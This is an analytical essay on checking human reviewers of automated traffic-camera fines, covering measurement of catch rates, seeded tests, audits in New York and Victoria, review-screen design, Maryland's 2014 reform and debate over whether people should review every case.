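One driver's challenge can expose a fault that affects thousands of others, as the dashcam footage from the M5 did in England. But drivers who have already paid may not benefit.

In October 2026 a South Australian court case collapsed against a motorcyclist allegedly caught at 168 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. Police then found that they had been testing their mobile speed cameras at the wrong time of day to meet the standard for evidence in court. According to Head Topics' *SA Police withdraw 8,383 mobile speed camera fines worth $4.7 million* (2026), they withdrew 8,383 unpaid fines worth about A$4.7 million but refused to refund the 70,184 that drivers had paid, which were nearly nine out of ten of the fines affected.

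Canberra's authorities took a similar position. They had failed to update a legal document to cover seatbelt detection, which put about 13,000 fines in doubt. Drivers had paid around 6,500 of them, and the agency in charge considered those cases "settled", WhichCar reported. The other drivers could dispute their fines or ask the agency to withdraw them.

Officials in both places insisted that the cameras had correctly recorded the offences. If so, the drivers who paid were guilty, and refusing to refund them harmed no innocent person. Refusing refunds would be much harder to defend after a fault like Baltimore's, where the recorded speeds were wrong and the city refunded tickets without waiting for each driver to object.

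Western Australia's dropped prosecutions fall somewhere in between. In *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026), Julie Freeman, an opposition politician, asked what the government would tell people who had paid similar fines instead of contesting them. She had an obvious political interest in asking, but the question is fair. A driver who honestly believed that her passenger was belted may have had a good defence in November 2025 and no way of knowing it. According to 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), Whitby's government was meanwhile expanding the programme, with four fixed cameras due to start issuing fines on 1 December 2026.

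## How can an agency tell whether its reviewers catch errors?

Before a state adds more cameras, it should find out how many wrong fines its reviewers are letting through. It can't learn this from successful objections, because many wrongly fined drivers pay without objecting. The override rate is easier to calculate, but it counts only the cases that reviewers stopped.

### Three offices and their override rates

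The table compares three invented offices, each of which reviews 10,000 flags.

| | Accurate software, careful staff | Poor software, inattentive staff | Accurate software, staff who reject unclear pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 95 | 95 | 50 |
| Correct flags rejected | 5 | 5 | 1,950 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
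| Wrongful penalties | 5 | 905 | 50 |

The careful and inattentive offices would both report 100 rejections and an override rate of 1%, although the careful office fines five innocent drivers and the inattentive one fines 905. The office with the highest override rate misses half of the wrong flags, even though it looks the most independent of its software.

Real override rates are just as hard to interpret. New York City's speed cameras send their images first to the contractor Verra, formerly American Traffic Solutions, the company in the Florida cases. City technicians then check the events that Verra accepts. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) found that Verra rejected 36.6% of speeding events in 2022 and 41.5% in the first half of 2023. The most common reason for rejection was a missing or temporary number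 plate, which accounted for 748,468 events in those six months. Many of those drivers were presumably speeding, but the city couldn't send them a bill. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the cameras were getting worse or the reviewers stricter.

Comparing the rejection rates of individual cameras is more useful. In December 2022 Verra rejected 950 of the 1,031 events from one camera in Brooklyn, mostly on the ground that the picture showed no vehicle. When the auditors examined ten rejections of this type, they found a vehicle in four, and Verra admitted that it had misapplied the rule. An unusual rate can show an agency where to look, but someone has to check the pictures to find out whether the reviewers were wrong.

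### From errors caught to errors missed

An agency that knows its reviewers' catch rate can estimate how many errors got past them:

errors missed = errors caught × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, they miss one for every four they catch. The next table applies the formula to the roughly 23,000 cases that Queensland's revenue office rejected in 2024, treating every rejection as a caught error.

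| Assumed catch rate | Errors missed | Share of the 114,000 fines issued |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 1,200 | 1% |
| 80% | 5,750 | 5% |
| 50% | 23,000 | 20% |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of Queensland's wrongful penalties, because officials also reject cases when the picture is poor or they decide to be lenient. If only one rejection in ten involved a driver who had done nothing wrong, the office would have caught 2,300 errors. At a catch rate of 80%, it would have missed another 575, or about 0.5% of the fines.

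To use the formula properly, an agency therefore has to record why reviewers reject cases. The ICO's *Human review* recommends logging reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them. For camera fines, a short list of reasons would do, such as "not a phone", "wrong plate" or "too blurred to judge". The agency must also measure the catch rate, which it can do by planting errors or by looking for real ones among the fines it has issued.

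### Planting cases with known answers

An office could make a seeded test case by photographing a volunteer driver holding a wallet, or by changing one character of the plate in a genuine record. If a reviewer approves the case, the system blocks the notice and records a miss. The ICO lists a similar idea, "mystery shopping exercises", among its options for organisations to consider.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 67% to 89%. In the Queensland illustration, that range corresponds to between about 2,900 and 11,300 missed errors. If reviewers caught 400 of 500, the interval would narrow to between 76% and 83%. Five hundred tests would add less than 0.4% to the revenue office's annual caseload. Divided among eight reviewers, they would give a good estimate for the office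 but only a rough one for each person, so a single year's score would be weak grounds for disciplining someone.

The office should also plant some clear offences. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Airports have run tests like this for years. Their X-ray systems project stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real baggage, and many countries require this. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they score below a minimum (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The planted threats also give screeners feedback and make targets less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

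At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. But that score is only meaningful if the threats look real. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, 34% were found to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for pictures of loose items in trays, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. A fines office could make the same mistake by planting a badly edited number plate, and its reviewers would then get credit for spotting the editing.

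The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, does more to hide its tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents suspects and addresses, prepares evidence and delivers it through the police property room. Police officers let the division submit requests in their names. The laboratory aims for tests to equal 5% of each section's completed cases, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Traffic tests should be easier to disguise, because the reviewer sees only a computer file.

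Analysts still recognised 51 of the 901 tests they completed between 2015 and 2018. The handwriting on some forms seemed too neat to be a police officer's, and one examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar". To learn which details reveal a test, the laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who correctly identifies one and charges a dollar for a wrong guess.

Hiding the tests seems worth the effort. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 American study in which laboratories received both announced tests and samples disguised as ordinary work. The laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples.

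In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory, but that rating depends on what it counts as an error. Examiners never wrongly matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns and never wrongly ruled out a true match. However, they answered "inconclusive" for 74% of the pairs from different guns and 31% of those from the same gun, and the laboratory accepted these answers because it had deliberately included poor-quality evidence. A fines office needs a similar rule for "unsure" answers. If an unsure reviewer drops the case, an innocent driver isn't fined. If the case goes to a colleague instead, as doubtful images do in Victoria, the test isn't over until the colleague decides.

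The Houston tests also revealed mistakes outside the analysis. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box on a form requesting a fingerprint examination. The laboratory responded by having a third person look for the tick. If a fines office also ran its tests through every stage, it could measure how often two reviewers miss the same error, instead of assuming that they work independently.

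A test programme is of little use if nobody collects the results or if the scores are unreliable. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, found that American airports had sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) incomplete results from tests using projected threat images in every year from 2009 to 2014. The TSA had done no national analysis of the results it did receive. In 2015 it also decided that results from one of its undercover testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably higher than screeners' real performance. It later hired a contractor to validate the tests independently.

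A camera contractor benefits from easy tests, so it should not write its own. British airports test their screeners with a common set of pictures, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*, which lists the library approved for their screening equipment. A state road authority could keep a similar library of difficult traffic cases and change it often enough that reviewers don't learn the answers.

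### Re-examining fines that have gone out

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. An agency can look for real errors by drawing a random sample of issued fines and having someone examine them again without knowing what the earlier reviewers decided. The sample should also include some rejected cases, because if it contains only fines, the new examiner knows that colleagues approved every one.

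An agency that finds no errors in a random sample of 300 fines could still have an error rate of about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. At Queensland's volume, a 1% error rate would mean about 1,100 wrongful penalties a year. The agency needs a bigger sample to rule out a lower rate.

If the agency records why it rejects cases, it can also use the sample to estimate its reviewers' catch rate, the share of errors they stop. Suppose an office issues 114,000 fines and records that its reviewers stopped 5,000 wrong flags. It re-examines 1,000 of the fines and finds ten errors, or 1%, which suggests that reviewers missed about 1,140 in total. They therefore caught 5,000 of roughly 6,140 errors, or 81%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate could be from about 71% to 89%.

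This calculation assumes that the new examiner finds every visible error in the sample, but a tired one will miss some. Having two people examine each case separately helps, because their disagreements show how difficult the cases are. The Houston laboratory did something similar with firearms evidence. Second examiners there normally see the first examiner's notes, but managers hid the notes in 40 cases. According to Hundl and colleagues, the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of those cases, and agreed each time after discussing them. In a fines office, if two trained reviewers disagree about whether an object is a phone, that might be reason enough to drop the fine.

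An overall sample can also miss a faulty camera. In Baltimore, one camera had an error rate of 58%, but a sample of 300 tickets from a network of 83 cameras would include only three or four of its tickets if each camera issued the same number. To find faulty cameras, an agency should sample each camera's tickets separately, starting with new cameras and any with unusual rejection rates.

Neither planted errors nor re-examination will find errors that can't be seen in the case file, because a second examiner sees the same wrong speed limit as the first. If an office planted a case with a wrong limit, every reviewer would approve it, however attentive they were. Their score of zero would show only that the file lacked the information needed to catch the error, which the office should already have known.

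To find these errors, an agency has to compare a sample of cases with evidence from outside the file, such as a log of what the signs displayed, and inspect the equipment. According to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*, operators check those cameras before and after each session. These checks could reveal a faulty camera, but they can't help a driver whose plate somebody has copied.

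### What the auditors examined

Public auditors are well placed to make these checks because they don't depend on revenue from the fines. Auditors in New York and Victoria have examined large camera programmes. Both approved of how fines were issued but criticised other parts of the programmes, and neither published a catch rate.

The New York City Comptroller was mainly concerned that the city did not review the events Verra rejected. The city's transport department had decided not to, and its contract gave it no access to the pictures. The auditors examined 195 of the 424,528 events that Verra rejected in the last six weeks of 2022. They found 12 wrong rejections, including one in which Verra had mistaken a postal vehicle for an ambulance or fire engine. For another 11, Verra had no records to support its decision.

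In all 12 mistakes, the vehicle's owner wrongly avoided a penalty. The audit also concluded that the department issued notices accurately, but its description of its methods does not mention re-examining any notices. The auditors reviewed 195 cases in which nobody was fined, but apparently none that led to a fine. They did check whether 100 cameras stood where the records put them and whether 50 had had their annual calibration inspection, which could expose some hidden errors.

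The New York City Comptroller estimated that wrong and unsupported rejections cost about $865,500 in revenue over the six weeks, but cautioned that the sample results could not be projected to all rejected events. The transport department agreed to obtain the pictures and check samples of them. It should check samples of issued notices too. If managers look only for offences that staff wrongly dropped, reviewers may learn that approving a doubtful case is safer than rejecting it.

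In June 2026 VAGO concluded that Victoria's process for verifying phone and seatbelt images was "working as intended". It cited the series of independent checks and the contractor Jenoptik's meetings with the police about doubtful images. These features of the process are good reasons to expect careful review, but the audit does not report how many wrong flags reviewers stopped or how many of the 188,493 fines were mistaken.

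The department in charge oversaw its contractor more closely than New York's did. It checked images that Jenoptik had rejected and asked the company to explain its decisions. It also measured Jenoptik against 21 performance indicators, eight of which covered the accuracy of the cameras, the software and the human review. The department sampled the data itself for some indicators but accepted Jenoptik's figures for others without checking them. VAGO does not identify which ones, so it is unclear whether the unchecked figures included those on the accuracy of human review. The department accepted a recommendation to verify Jenoptik's figures independently.

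VAGO also found a gap in the software records. The department approved a change in March 2024, and Jenoptik tried it on two cameras, but there were no records of what happened after May. Until a new version went onto every camera in December 2025, the department could not be certain which version was running. This makes any trend in the reviewers' work from that period harder to interpret, because a rise in rejections could reflect a change in either the software or the staff.

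### When the pictures have to go

To check reviewers' work later, an agency has to keep pictures, many of which show people who did nothing wrong. Victoria's regulations limit storage to 24 hours for images that the software rejects and 30 days for those that a person rejects later. The department and Jenoptik can keep images for up to six months if they need them for monitoring.

The department broke the six-month limit while assessing the software's accuracy. Its procedure allowed it to keep images indefinitely if it was using them to improve the software, although the regulations do not permit it to keep them that long. It also kept some rejected images too long in emails and documents about Jenoptik's decisions. Jenoptik's backup system stored images for seven years until the audit led the company to change it in February 2026.

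The department and the auditors at VAGO, the two public bodies responsible for checking the system, had not worked out between them how to do it lawfully. The department blamed VAGO for some of the delay, saying it had kept the software-testing images to answer a VAGO request for a different audit and had not known that it could refuse. VAGO replied that the department had never warned it that the request would mean keeping images beyond the limit.

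The privacy rules exist because the pictures can show the faces of drivers and passengers, and a large archive of them would put at risk millions of people who had committed no offence. But early deletion also makes a careless reviewer's mistakes harder to find. In New York, Verra purged rejected events after 45 days, so the auditors could examine only those from the most recent weeks. If an agency discovers in December that a reviewer has been confusing wallets with phones since January, it can't go back and check the pictures that person rejected early in the year.

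A six-month limit on keeping images still leaves enough time for routine checks. A person who spends a minute on each image can re-examine 300 in five hours. An agency that draws a sample every month can finish checking it long before the deadline and then delete the images. It can keep a record of the results, including the camera, the software version, each reviewer's decision and the reason for it. For seeded tests, it can use staged photographs of volunteers who have agreed to let the agency keep the pictures.

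## Which design choices make review meaningful, and what do they cost?

If tests show that reviewers miss too many errors, an agency can change how they review cases on screen, what happens to a case before it reaches them, or the rules and contracts that govern the programme. Telling staff to concentrate harder is cheaper but may not help, because the students who missed the robot's mistakes said they were already trying hard.

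### At the desk

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may simply agree with it. One remedy is to make her record her own answer before she sees the machine's. Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it interrupts the habit of accepting a suggestion.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient.

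| Design | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Making people answer first, wait, or click a button before seeing the AI's answer more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, and it did not reduce accuracy overall. But people who never saw the AI's mistakes did even better on those questions. Answering first was not clearly better than waiting or clicking, so a simple pause might help as much. Participants also found these designs more complex. Those who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide for an agency choosing a review screen.

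The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a compulsory check can use up scarce time, become a formality or make people stick to a mistaken first view.

Hiding the machine's answer is also difficult in camera review, where an image is usually in the queue only because the software flagged it. An agency could hide which offence the software suspected and ask the reviewer what she sees. It could also mix in images in which the software found no offence. If Queensland's camera company added one of these for every ten flagged images, reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 750 extra hours a year.

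Number plates are easier because the reviewer can type the characters before she sees the software's reading, and the system can hold the case if the two differ. At ten seconds a plate, this would take about 380 hours a year for the 137,000 cases that reach Queensland's revenue office. This check would not help with speed readings.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason for approving a fine can also make approval less automatic. If they have to explain a rejection but can approve with one click, approving is less work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied unequal effort with 2,784 participants, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. When participants had to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

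An agency could avoid this by asking for a reason from a short list in either case, such as "phone in left hand" or "object unclear". If choosing a reason took each of Queensland's two officials five seconds a case, it would add 380 hours a year. The main danger is that staff will learn to click the same reason without looking. The agency can detect some of this by checking whether the reasons match the pictures.

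Beck and colleagues found that bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so paying reviewers to be accurate may not improve their reviews. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but that doesn't mean training can make a trusting employee sceptical.

Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second adds little work where two people already check each case. The agency has to include some cases that the first reviewer rejected, or the second will know that the first approved them all. Where only one person checks each case, adding a one-minute second check would take about 2,300 hours a year at the volume of Queensland's revenue office. An agency with few staff could reserve the second check for fines that would lead to a driver losing her licence.

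### Before the desk

Cedar Rapids, New York and England all issued mistaken fines that a computer could have blocked by comparing each case with another record. An agency can keep a register of each camera's location, speed limit, operating hours and first day of enforcement, and block any case that conflicts with it.

Checking the camera's speed limit setting against the register takes little work once the register exists, but someone has to keep the register accurate. If a technician copies the limit from the camera's settings into the register, the two will match even when both are wrong. The person who updates the register should therefore read the limit from the sign on the road.

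Exemption lists need more caution. A medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt belongs to a person, but the camera identifies a car, so a match between the plate and the list does not prove that the exempt person was in the unbelted seat. A match is still a good reason to hold the case and ask the owner before issuing a fine. The agency would also have to follow the rules on health data.

An agency can also watch for sudden changes in the number of cars a camera flags. Suppose a camera flags an average of 40 cars a day. If only chance affected the number, then on 99.7% of days it would stay between about 21 and 59, which is within three standard deviations (3 × √40) of the average. If the number suddenly rose to 90, the system could hold the camera's notices until a technician had inspected the camera.

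With 100 such cameras, chance would cause a false alarm about every four days. At two hours each, the inspections would take about 200 hours a year. The actual number of false alarms would be higher, because roadworks and school holidays also change the traffic. Comparing flags per 1,000 passing vehicles would prevent some false alarms.

This method can't find a fault that was there from the start, because there is no normal period to compare against. It would also have missed the English fault, which was too rare to change a camera's total noticeably.

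### Dividing 5,000 staff hours

These checks and the reviewers' pay come out of the same budget. Suppose an agency has 5,000 staff hours a year and 100,000 proposed penalties, of which 1,000 contain visible errors and another 1,000 contain hidden ones. The table compares two ways to use the hours, based on assumed numbers of errors caught.

| | Three minutes a case | One minute a case, plus checks on cameras and settings |
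|---|---|---|
| Hours spent reviewing cases | 5,000 | About 1,700 |
| Hours spent checking cameras and settings | 0 | About 3,300 |
| Visible errors caught | 700 | 600 |
| Hidden errors caught | 0 | 500 |
| Wrongful penalties left | 1,300 | 900 |

Shortening the review lets 100 more visible errors through, but the camera checks catch 500 hidden ones, so 400 fewer innocent drivers are fined. In this example, the first minute of review uses staff time best, taking less than three hours for each error caught. The camera checks take about seven hours per error, and the extra two minutes of review takes about 33 hours.

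Which plan is better depends on how many hidden errors there are and whether the checks can find them. The two plans do equally well if the checks catch 100 hidden errors, and the longer review is better if they catch fewer. If most hidden errors involve cars that the registered owner has sold, inspecting cameras will find almost none of them. An agency therefore needs to estimate how common each type of error is before it moves staff away from on-screen review.

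Both plans use 5,000 hours, which cost $250,000 at the $50 an hour used earlier for Portland, or $2.50 per proposed penalty. An agency that finds neither result acceptable could pay for more hours or issue fewer fines.

### Around the desk

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has pointed out that people who oversee algorithms are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A volume limit deals with this directly by tying the number of cases to the staff available:

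maximum cases = staff hours × 60 ÷ minutes promised per case

An agency with 5,000 hours of reviewers' time that promises three minutes per case can review at most 100,000 cases. If the cameras flag 120,000, the other 20,000 lapse, as tickets did in Seattle. At $100 a fine, the agency could lose up to $2 million, while reviewing those cases would take 1,000 hours and cost $50,000. In most programmes, a limit would therefore push managers to hire more reviewers.

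An agency could get around a limit by shortening the promised review time, so someone else should set that time. A limit also lets some dangerous drivers go unpunished when staff are short, and a reviewer may not pay attention for the full three minutes that a case is on the screen.

A rule for stopping faulty cameras should specify in advance what evidence is enough and who can stop a camera. In England, National Highways took nearly nine months after the first alert to stop sending the cameras' data to the police. A rule could have required it to stop sending a camera's data as soon as footage showed a mismatch between the camera and the sign. To keep a mistaken complaint from ending enforcement on a dangerous road, the agency could ask for footage or a failed test before acting. It could also hold the notices while the camera kept recording, then issue the valid ones later.

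Refunding everyone affected by a fault spares innocent drivers from having to discover the fault and apply for a refund. The cost depends on the agency's records. Suppose 10,000 drivers each paid $40 and a fault made 500 of the fines wrong. An agency that can identify the 500 refunds $20,000. One that can't must refund all 10,000 drivers to be sure of reaching them, at a total of $400,000, or $800 for each innocent driver. The 9,500 guilty drivers also get their money back. That is a serious objection to a general refund, but refusing one leaves innocent drivers out of pocket because the agency kept poor records.

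Paying a contractor more when more fines go out can weaken the other safeguards. Snow lists questionable incentive schemes and targets among the reasons people distrust parking enforcement in Britain. A flat fee removes the contractor's gain from each approval, but it may also tempt the company to do as little work as possible. The contract therefore needs performance targets, and someone other than the contractor has to measure the results.

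A flat fee does not remove the government's own interest in revenue from fines. VAGO estimates that Victoria's phone and seatbelt cameras raised about A$89 million in fines between July 2023 and June 2025. The forecast in the programme's business case was A$81 million over a slightly longer period. A government that has already budgeted for that money may be slow to suspend a camera whose reliability is in doubt.

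### Maryland's 2014 reform

Maryland wrote several of these measures into law the same year Baltimore's audit became public. The Maryland General Assembly's *Speed Monitoring Systems Reform Act of 2014* (2014) makes contractors pay for mistakes in the cases they send for review.

The Act calls such a mistake an "erroneous violation", meaning a case that appears inaccurate because of a technical matter under the contractor's control. Examples include a mismatched number plate, a stopped car, a wrongly measured speed and a speed too low for a ticket. The term also covers pictures taken outside a school zone's permitted hours or by a camera with an expired calibration certificate. A reviewer who sees only a photograph and a speed cannot detect several of these errors.

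If more than 5% of a contractor's cases in a calendar year are erroneous, the contractor owes damages of at least half the fine for each one. It must also cover any reimbursements the local government has paid. The maximum fine under the Act was $40, so the damages for an error at that level were at least $20. If a contractor submitted 100,000 cases with $40 fines, it would owe nothing under this clause for 5,000 errors, but at least $100,020 for 5,001. A contractor well below the threshold has little financial reason to improve further, unless its contract is stricter than the Act requires.

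The Act counts errors in cases submitted for review, so the company can owe money even for errors that police catch before a ticket goes out. This gives the company a financial reason to screen cases properly, but only if someone finds the errors. If 8% of cases are wrong and reviewers notice half of them, the recorded error rate is 4% and the company pays nothing.

Other parts of the Act rely less on the reviewer. A laboratory chosen by the local government and independent of the manufacturer must calibrate each camera every year. When a camera moves to a new location, signs must be up for at least 15 days before citations can begin. The Act also widened an existing ban on paying contractors based on the number of citations issued or paid.

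Drivers can ask a local official to review a citation before the deadline for contesting it. That official may not work for the contractor or take part in the original reviews, and must cancel the citation if the violation is erroneous. The local government must also make written complaints and its answers available to the public.

Maryland's deadlines make it harder for an agency to withhold citations while it checks a camera that may be inaccurate. The agency generally has two weeks to mail a citation to the owner of a car registered in the state, so withholding citations during a three-week inspection would let many speeding drivers avoid a penalty. This gives the agency a reason to inspect quickly, but also a reason to avoid inspecting the camera at all.

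A fall in recorded errors would be weak evidence that the reform worked, because contractors might be submitting better cases or reviewers might be missing more of the bad ones. Repeating an independent audit of issued tickets would help separate these explanations. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, Maryland's code still contains the definition of an erroneous violation and now also covers state agencies that run cameras on certain highways.

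### Victoria's missing commissioner

An overseer can look for errors that neither the contractor nor the agency has much reason to find. From 2012, after an audit of its speed cameras, Victoria had a Road Safety Camera Commissioner who took complaints, investigated the cameras' accuracy and independently reviewed the system.

In March 2026 Victoria's parliament abolished the post of speed camera commissioner, which had been vacant since the end of October 2025. The Victorian Government's *Road safety camera system oversight* confirms that the main oversight functions went to the Department of Justice and Community Safety, which also manages the cameras. The government says the system had matured and no longer needed a separate overseer. Zachariah reports in *Speed camera commissioner role axed by Victorian Government* that it had earlier presented the closure as a way to "streamline governance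 and reduce administrative burden".

An overseer can find problems that reviews of individual fines can miss. In 2022 the commissioner, Neville Taylor, helped get thousands of speeding fines overturned because a 40 km/h stretch of highway in Frankston was confusing to drivers. A reviewer looking at any one of those cases would have seen a car exceeding the limit, but an investigation of the site could help every driver fined there.

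The commissioner's other, less dramatic work included four new recommendations in the 2024–25 annual report, one of them about missing or inaccurate information on the government's camera website (Road Safety Camera Commissioner, *News and publications*, 2025). A government could reasonably ask whether such work needs a separate office when the Auditor-General can also examine the programme. The department also says it still commissions independent performance reviews.

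But an auditor responsible for the whole public sector can't respond to every complaint about a camera, and the department now handles complaints about a system it runs itself. The number of offences is also large. The Premier of Victoria's *More Victorian Drivers Doing The Right Thing* (2026) reports 322,762 camera offences for April to June 2025, or about 3,500 a day, and announces 35 new fixed cameras.

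Some outside checks can be smaller than a permanent office. VAGO praised the department for having another company, separate from the contractor that operates the phone-detection software, test changes to it. Researchers at the Auburn University Transportation Research Institute in Alabama have gone further. With access to the raw data, they reviewed part of the output of Acusensus's software and compared their decisions with those of the company's reviewers. Disagreements would show which decisions to examine more closely, though agreement wouldn't prove that both groups were right.

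Tony Guerrero, writing for the Queensland Audit Office, advises public-sector leaders to test controls such as human review regularly and to seek an independent review if they aren't confident in them. Leaders who are confident without good reason may not seek one, but a commissioner with a legal duty to investigate can act without their request.

### Should a person still check every case?

Green (2021) thinks governments have relied on human oversight too readily. He argues that people often can't do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring their approval makes a flawed system look legitimate and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. The company whose camera recorded a bus at 81 mph did something similar when it said human review should have caught the error.

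He would make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. For example, a police force that wanted to use cameras to detect drivers on their phones might have to run a trial and publish how often its reviewers caught errors before issuing any fines.

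One reply is that institutions can fail in the same ways as reviewers. A council could approve a long technical report without reading it, and a system that passed its first review could become faulty after an upgrade, as England's cameras did. Human review also sometimes works. Allegheny's call workers corrected many scores that were too low, and reviewers in Queensland reject nearly all of the software's flags. Green's proposal could accommodate both examples, since Green calls for evidence about human oversight, not a ban on it.

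Others argue that people have a right to an individual human decision, whether or not it improves accuracy. On this view, the state owes anyone it punishes the attention of a person who can consider their circumstances and answer for the result. A camera may correctly record a driver at 20 km/h over the limit, but it can't decide whether she deserves leniency because she was taking an injured child to hospital.

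But an official who reviews the case before the fine is issued can't decide that either, because the photograph doesn't show where the driver was going. An official who hears her explanation after she objects can give her much more of the attention she is owed. However, a right that depends on objecting does little for someone who never opens the letter or can't face a dispute. A defender of individual decisions could therefore insist on review both before the fine and after an objection, but would have to accept either a larger staff or fewer fines.

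A third position is to automate the clear cases and spend the savings on testing and remedies. Speeding is the best candidate, because an official looking at a still photograph can add little when two independent units agree on a speed and an automatic check confirms the limit. Green comes close to this position, since he mainly accepts algorithmic decisions that need little discretion and come from a trustworthy algorithm. Phone use is a weaker candidate, because a person can often see when a supposed phone is actually a wallet.

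It is hard to decide which cases are clear. A computer using the wrong speed limit would have classed the English motorway cases as clear. Michigan's automated fraud findings followed fixed rules too, and the agency later reversed 85% of those it reviewed. A government that stops paying reviewers might also promise to spend the savings on more testing, then cut the testing budget in a difficult year, as Victoria cut its commissioner.

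An agency could test part of this argument before removing any reviewers. It could choose 10,000 speeding cases that its software had classified as clear and have reviewers examine them as usual, which would take about 170 hours at a minute a case. If they stopped 60 wrongful fines that no automatic check had caught, it would be hard to justify removing the reviewers. If they stopped none, the agency would still need to use seeded test cases to find out whether they had been paying attention before it removed them.
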